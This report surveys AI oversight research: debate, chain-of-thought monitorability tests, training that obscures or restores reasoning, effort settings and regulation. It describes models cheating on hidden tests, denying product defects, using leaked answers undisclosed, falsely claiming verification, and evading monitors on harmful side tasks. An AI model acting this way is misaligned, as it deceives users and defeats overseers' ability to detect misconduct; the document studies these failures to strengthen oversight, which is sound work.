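Debate still requires two models of similar ability, at least one with a reason to be truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that this is realistic and show that a judge can sometimes question a single model instead. Suppose a conclusion would survive errors in up to 1 percent of the judgements behind it. If the conclusion is wrong, more than 1 percent of the judgements must be wrong, so 459 random checks will find an error with 99 percent probability. The model also has to prove that it asked the right questions, which is most of the technical work. The method does not work when a single wrong judgement could reverse the conclusion, because the judge would have to check them all.

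An overseer with little time can ask for conclusions that would still hold if the reasoner had made a few mistakes. The reasoner can often do this by making a weaker claim. If 50 of 99 studies support a drug, it can report that the evidence is about evenly split instead of reporting that most studies support the drug. A few bad studies would not make the weaker claim wrong.

### Reading the chain of thought

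Early experiments gave some evidence that debate helps weaker language models judge stronger ones. AI companies also use a simpler check, in which a monitor, usually another language model, reads what a model wrote and flags signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a specified property of the model's behaviour from what it sees. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures this with 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which fall into three groups.

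In intervention tests, researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that can only be solved with one of certain theorems, and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can predict behaviour that the researchers can measure separately, such as cheating on a programming task.

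The basic score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses, is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. A monitor that flags 90 percent of the cases with the property and clears 80 percent of those without it scores 0.72. One that flags half the cases at random scores 0.25, and one that flags every case scores 0.

OpenAI found that most of the reasoning models it tested were fairly easy to monitor, and that monitorability rose as their chains of thought grew longer. The tests included OpenAI's own models, such as GPT-5 Thinking, and three from other developers. In almost every setting, a monitor that saw only actions and final answers did much worse than one that saw the reasoning. Monitorability was much lower on a test of sycophancy, where a model changes its judgement to please the user.

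Giving a model less time to reason makes its answers less accurate and also makes the model harder to oversee. If it answers immediately, the monitor can read only the answer. Longer reasoning can help the monitor even when it does not improve the answer, because the additional text may show how the model went wrong.

A monitor does not need a complete record of the model's reasoning. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The chain of thought is incomplete, but a monitor that can supply the missing step can still follow it. This makes monitorability a more practical requirement than a full account of the model's computation.

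### Spending the overseer's budget

OpenAI also tested different monitors, with varying amounts of thinking time, on the same GPT-5 Thinking model. Larger, more capable monitors generally did better, and reasoning models became better monitors when they thought for longer. In a separate comparison where the monitor oversaw o4-mini, extra thinking time helped more when the monitor could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. An overseer with limited computing time should therefore secure access to the reasoning before giving the monitor more time to think.

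The overseer can also ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used a hint, while its earlier reasoning is still in the conversation. Across four OpenAI models, this improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short, and asking repeatedly improved it further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the answers to the follow-up questions and not the reasoning behind them. The models' reasoning revealed more than their answers to the user did, so an honest-sounding answer is a poor substitute for the chain of thought. This check uses no extra compute until an overseer decides that a case needs closer inspection. However, OpenAI tried only a few questions and describes the results as preliminary.

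Another way to make reasoning easier to check is to run a smaller model for longer. OpenAI trained a series of models, using up to about 100 times as much computation in initial training for some as for others, and tested each at several effort settings. A small model at high effort could be about as capable as a large model at low effort and easier to monitor. This may be because a larger model does more computation per token, so more of its work can happen without appearing in the text.

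With this choice, a developer must either use more computation to match the large model's ability or accept slightly lower ability for the same computation. OpenAI calls this the monitorability tax. The comparison does not include the longer wait for an answer, which could rule out the smaller model when an answer is needed within seconds. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one was noticeably out of line with the rest, so some of the differences may be due to chance. It measured ability only on mathematics, science and programming, and the tradeoff may differ for other work.

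### What the scores can miss

Monitorability scores also depend on how researchers decide that a model has misbehaved. Suppose a model gets a question wrong 20 percent of the time, with or without a prompt that encourages it to fail on purpose. In 30 attempts under each condition, it might by chance make five mistakes without the prompt and eight with it. If researchers attribute the difference to the prompt, the monitor's score will fall because it didn't find signs of deliberate failure, even though the reasoning contains none.

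Guan and colleagues found that this had happened in one of their own tests. Monitorability seemed to drop late in a training run, but by then the prompt had almost no effect on the model, and most of what remained was noise. They now use 18 of the 30 attempts to determine whether the prompt has a clear effect on a question, and the other 12 for scoring. If fewer than 10 percent of the questions qualify, they do not report a score. This correction removes the scores for the stage where the apparent drop occurred.

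A checker can know that a hint affects a model's answers without knowing which answers it caused. Suppose the model chooses a particular option 30 percent of the time without the hint and 50 percent of the time with it. The hint could have caused as few as 20 of every 100 answers, if the model would have chosen the option in the other 30 cases anyway. It could also have caused all 50, if the 30 cases in which the model would have chosen the option without the hint are all different ones. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that researchers usually cannot identify the outcomes an intervention caused, so any score for detecting them is partly an estimate.

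OpenAI lists further limits of the tests. Each test covers one kind of behaviour, and many kinds remain untested. The tests may be unrealistic, or models may recognize them as tests and behave differently. As models misbehave less often in tests, researchers will have fewer examples for measuring whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour. Tests of ordinary problem solving would still work, but it is unclear how well they predict whether a monitor would catch real misconduct.

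OpenAI released most of the data for these tests in April 2026, so other developers can now run many of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses the tests to compare Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size. The two models were equally monitorable on the process tests and on one test of cheating.

### Training that hides or reveals reasoning

Training can change what a model's chain of thought reveals. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, did not noticeably reduce monitorability in two of its large training runs, and increased it early on. Two runs are too few to rule out a decline with more training. Guan and colleagues report that OpenAI tries to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought itself.

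Training a model directly against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to keep misbehaving while making the misconduct harder to read, according to a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues cited in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026). An overseer who counts only the misconduct visible in the reasoning would then overestimate the improvement. Not training directly against a monitor may not be enough to prevent this loss of readability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also cites work by Hadida and colleagues (2026) in which training that judged only a model's outputs could still make its reasoning more obscure, even on new tasks.

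Limits on length can also make reasoning less informative. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, and had another model rate the completeness and readability of its reasoning from 0 to 4. On hard science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then tried to reverse the loss with a second stage of training that rewarded reasoning for being informative about the answer.

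For each question x, they sample n chains of thought z₁, …, zₙ and the answers o₁, …, oₙ that follow them. The reward for the ith chain is

(1/|oᵢ|) · [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where |oᵢ| is the length of the answer in tokens. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 on average across all the chains, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. If the answer is equally likely after every chain, the reward is 0, because reading the reasoning would not help anyone predict the answer. The training concentrates on the less informative chains. It also limits changes in which answers follow a given chain, so that the model has little incentive to give ordinary words a private meaning. It uses no monitor and no examples of misconduct.

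On the science questions, this recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability and kept 80 percent of the token savings. On contest mathematics, it recovered only 24 percent and kept 73 percent of the savings. A developer can therefore have reasoning that is fairly short and fairly easy to monitor, but with some loss.

The researchers also tested two models that had learned to conceal misconduct. One wrote programs that passed the visible tests but often failed hidden ones, and the other answered customers' questions about defective products.

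| | Before the second stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating programs the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Honest programs the monitor wrongly flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Defects the customer-service model denies | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| False denials the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

When Anwar and colleagues simply rewarded the programming model for writing more, its reasoning grew to about the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9 percent of the cheating. Longer reasoning therefore does not explain the improvement. Much of the benefit came from both models misbehaving less often after the training. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating programs, and the customer-service model still denied defects far more often than before it learned to conceal them, when the rate was 0.7 percent.

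Anwar and colleagues do not know whether these gains would survive further training or a model that tries to avoid detection. Citing Google DeepMind, they also note that its model Gemini 4 Argon usually writes out its reasoning but can omit information when told to. An overseer therefore has to test separately how much a model can withhold, because a good monitorability score under ordinary conditions measures what the model tends to reveal.

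## Rules and practice for models with adjustable thinking time

A requirement that depends on thinking time needs a way to state how much time the model had. Developers mostly sell that time in named levels, but the same name can mean different amounts of thinking on different models.

### How products expose the budget

Anthropic's *Effort*, a documentation page for programmers, lists five effort levels for the newest Claude models: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The default is high for most models but medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. A program that leaves the level unset therefore drops from high to medium when its owner switches from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. The levels also vary between models, so "high" produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5. A rule that required "at least high effort" would therefore change in meaning with each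 release.

Effort is not a strict cap, and Anthropic offers a separate hard limit on the total length of the thinking and the reply. At lower effort levels, the model also makes fewer and shorter tool calls. In long agent tasks at low effort, Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip searches or checks, or to stop early. Nobody can turn off thinking on Opus 5.5, so an auditor cannot test that model with a thinking budget of zero.

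Paying ChatGPT users have had a slider to set GPT-5.6 Sol's effort since August, when OpenAI published *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update on the model's safety tests. Ansari (2026) reports in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they are in use, that Google offers four thinking levels for its Gemini 3 models. Ansari also found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all count reasoning tokens separately from answer tokens.

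Customers can see from these counts how much the model thought, but not what it thought. Many products show only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. On Claude models, thinking counts toward the output limit even when the customer never receives the text. A customer who gets only the count cannot run a monitor that reads the chain of thought.

### What developers report at each level

Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe its abilities and risks. In the introduction to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI promises curves across effort levels instead of single scores. But the card's tables on health questions and on prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that the model reads) give one figure per model. For example, the card lists a score of 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol against injections through search results and function calls, without giving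 an effort level.

OpenAI's explicit policy, set out in the August update, is to run all its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting that users can get, since that covers the vast majority of use, and its capability evaluations at maximum effort, to find an upper bound. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies at the lowest setting kept to OpenAI's policies, compared with 96.7 percent for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such decline in trials with real users. The simulated results don't show whether more thinking would close the gap.

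Some of the experiments on honesty suggest that extra thinking can make a model less safe, which weakens the case for testing safety only at the lowest setting. GPT-5, for example, gave more false answers as it thought for longer. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. The security company NeuralTrust reports that OpenAI traces this to the model's persistence at high reasoning effort. In one case it lists, the model wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it had not. A test at the lowest setting could easily miss that kind of dishonesty.

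GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with additional computation running in parallel. OpenAI treats the ordinary model's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's and runs separate tests where it judges that the additional computation could materially change the risk. This saves a great deal of testing, but it relies on the developer being able to tell in advance which risks depend on the computing budget.

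The honesty section of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that, under pressure, the model contradicted its own stated beliefs more often than other recent Claude models did. In coding tasks where the solution had leaked into the files, it used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1 percent of the time. The card doesn't give the effort level for either result. Anthropic also had another AI model probe Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 sessions, and that model could change the effort setting as it went. The published scores are averages over all the sessions, so they don't show whether behavior differed between settings.

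The same card does include two tests that vary thinking. In both, the model has to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. In SHADE-Arena, when the monitor could read its reasoning, Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected in 16 to 17 percent of attempts whether thinking was off, at low effort or at maximum effort. Even at maximum effort, the model wrote very little reasoning. In LinuxArena, it succeeded in about 22 percent of attempts with thinking off and 13 percent with it on. For each setting, Anthropic reports the most successful of several attack prompts, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to typical behaviour. They are still a good reason not to assume that the lowest thinking budget is the safest.

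Results by effort level are easier to find for capability. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5, reports that the score on a hard coding test rose from 11.5 percent at low effort to 30.9 percent at maximum, while GPT-5.5 stayed at around 5 to 6 percent however long it reasoned. The same summary gives Fable 5's rate of dishonest reports on failed coding sessions as 4.6 percent but doesn't state the effort level. Even for capability, more effort doesn't always improve results. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 to say that the model did best on one benchmark, Vending-Bench, at high effort rather than max.

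Calibration gets even less attention. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's November card, which describes Mythos 5.2 as "poorly calibrated" about the novelty of research ideas. That judgement comes from one exercise with expert teams in biology and related fields, not from a comparison of stated confidence with accuracy, either overall or at each effort level.

### What the law counts

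The main legal thresholds for advanced AI are based on the computation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. The UK's emerging code of practice, which is not law, uses comparable benchmarks. Ansari lists all three as "silent" on inference, the computation a model does when someone uses it.

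This leaves a gap because developers can trade one kind of computation for the other. In Ansari's example, an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons at length or samples many answers. The second model would fall below the EU threshold by a factor of ten. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and compute per answer. If the weights were equal, a model with a hundredth of the training compute would get the same score once it used a hundred times as much compute per answer. But the user chooses the compute per answer, often long after training ends, so a regulator would have to decide whose setting counts.

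Ansari's finding holds for the thresholds, which determine whom the rules cover, but it is too strong for the duties the rules impose. Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities and to give evaluation teams enough compute for long and repeated runs. This duty covers inference compute, though the Code doesn't specify a number of tokens and concerns testing for severe risks, not the honesty of everyday answers.

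California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also from 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the thinking budget for those assessments. Company policy can be more specific. OpenAI clearly commits to testing capability at maximum effort, though it also decides what "maximum" means.

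Regulators who wanted to go further could draw on some existing tools. Ansari examines twenty mechanisms that could apply while a model is in use: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari rates fifteen as "currently deployable", meaning that at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. These include counting reasoning tokens, monitoring chains of thought, limiting how fast a customer can send requests, and switching a deployment off. Of the other five, two need a few years of engineering, including attestation, in which secure hardware certifies which model produced an answer. Two need more basic research. The fifth, measuring the energy used by each request, is still speculative.

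Some of these mechanisms are less ready than "deployable" suggests. Ansari considers four parties who might try to defeat each one, at three levels of capability: the developer, the company that deploys the model, the user, and someone who modifies the model. Ansari rates counting reasoning tokens adequate in three of the eight combinations where it applies, and monitoring chains of thought in two of twelve. No mechanism is rated adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

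The weakness matters for any standard tied to the budget, because the company that the standard is meant to bind supplies the token count. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an April companion to the survey, Ansari describes a possible remedy in which special hardware keeps a separate record of the computation. That design is at an early stage, and Ansari concludes that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference compute.

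### How the budget changes an evaluation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much an evaluator's choice of token budget matters. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tests models on the same tasks with budgets from low to very high. The table also includes a separate AISI study of simulated attacks on computer networks.

| Tasks | Change in token budget | Change in measured result |
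|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 1 million to 10 million | Up about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million to 5 million | Up about 22% |
| Simulated network attacks | 10 million to 100 million | Up by as much as 59% |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | 2.5 million to 50 million | Length of task the best models can do rises from about 2 hours to 14 |
| Health questions | Beyond the usual budget | No further gain |

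In the row on short cybersecurity tasks, length means the time a skilled person would need for tasks on which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. A fixed token cap affects the longest tasks first. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have concluded that the models couldn't complete the attack.

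The token budget even changes how fast progress appears to be. AISI had estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can do was doubling every 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. That increase would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

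Large token budgets are expensive, and their returns diminish. In its earlier work on cyberattacks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate. If going from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds five percentage points, the next five points take 2 million more tokens, and the five after that 4 million more. AISI now recommends reporting the whole curve of success rate against budget. Its own curves show success at tasks where an agent can often check its work by running a program. A developer could publish honesty and calibration results in the same form by repeating the existing tests at each effort level.

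### Four ways to tie a standard to the budget

The simplest standard sets the same minimum requirements at every budget. Gema and colleagues come close to proposing this when they recommend testing safety at every reasoning length. OpenAI also has a minimum safety standard, but under its August policy it checks that standard only at the lowest setting. The best argument for common minimum requirements is that users often don't choose the budget. Someone whose software moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 may have dropped a level of effort without knowing it, and a false claim about completed work harms them equally at either level.

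A common floor is limited by what a model can achieve with its smallest budget. Suppose a regulator allowed an error rate of at most 5 percent at every setting. Qwen3.5-9B could not meet that limit without thinking, so at that setting it would have to decline every question, or its developer would have to withdraw the setting. Relaxing the limit to 30 percent would keep the fast setting available but would barely constrain the model after long thinking.

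Requirements could instead become stricter as the computing budget grows. Philosophers and logicians have standards that work this way, such as Skipper and Bjerring's, which is based on n steps of inference, but nobody seems to have proposed one as a rule for AI products. Such a rule would suit requirements that take substantial computation to meet. A model answering quickly might only have to state honestly what it left unchecked, while a model with a large budget would also have to compare its answer with its answers to related questions, since it would have enough computing time for the extra calls.

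A standard that rises with thinking time needs a unit to measure it, and the two obvious units, effort levels and tokens, don't work well. Effort levels mean different things on different models. Tokens are more precise, but the models that used the most tokens in Potash's audit were not the most coherent. A scale based on tokens would set the highest standard for the least efficient model. It would also give developers a reason to train models to think less, or to do more of their thinking outside the tokens counted as reasoning.

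A regulator could also set a minimum budget according to the stakes. AISI is working on similar minimums for evaluations, called "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model's results have stopped improving. The case for a minimum is most convincing for tests of dangerous abilities, because an attacker who can use 50 million tokens is not bound by an evaluator's cap of 2.5 million. Nobody seems to have proposed a minimum for ordinary use, such as a rule that a model must run at high effort when it checks drug interactions. Anthropic's advice on choosing an effort level is about difficulty, speed and cost, but its warning that Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip checks at low effort would be a good reason for such a rule.

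A minimum budget guarantees a model room to think, but the thinking may not help. On health questions, AISI's models stopped improving within their usual budgets, and on obscure facts longer thinking can produce more false answers. The minimum is also hard to set in advance. By AISI's rule of thumb, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. But AISI also reports that the tokens needed grow as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so the hour-long task would need only about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. These two estimates of the increase differ by a factor of more than ten.

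The last option ties the monitor's budget to the model's without restricting the model's. Theorists of debate have studied this relation most closely, but their guarantees depend on a second model that searches for errors. No developer or regulator seems to have set a ratio for an ordinary monitor. A ratio would help with long tasks, because a monitor that can read 100,000 tokens covers all of a run of that length but only 0.2 percent of a run of 50 million. With such a ratio, a developer that accepted the monitorability tax by running a smaller model for longer would also have to pay for more monitoring.

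If a monitor's budget were a fixed share of the model's reasoning tokens, the runs with the least reasoning would get the least monitoring. In the LinuxArena test, Mythos 5.1 was hardest to catch when thinking was turned off and a prompt limited it to one short sentence per turn. Such a monitor would have had almost no budget for those attempts. Counting the model's actions as well as its reasoning would help, but a harmful action can be as short as a single command that weakens a firewall.
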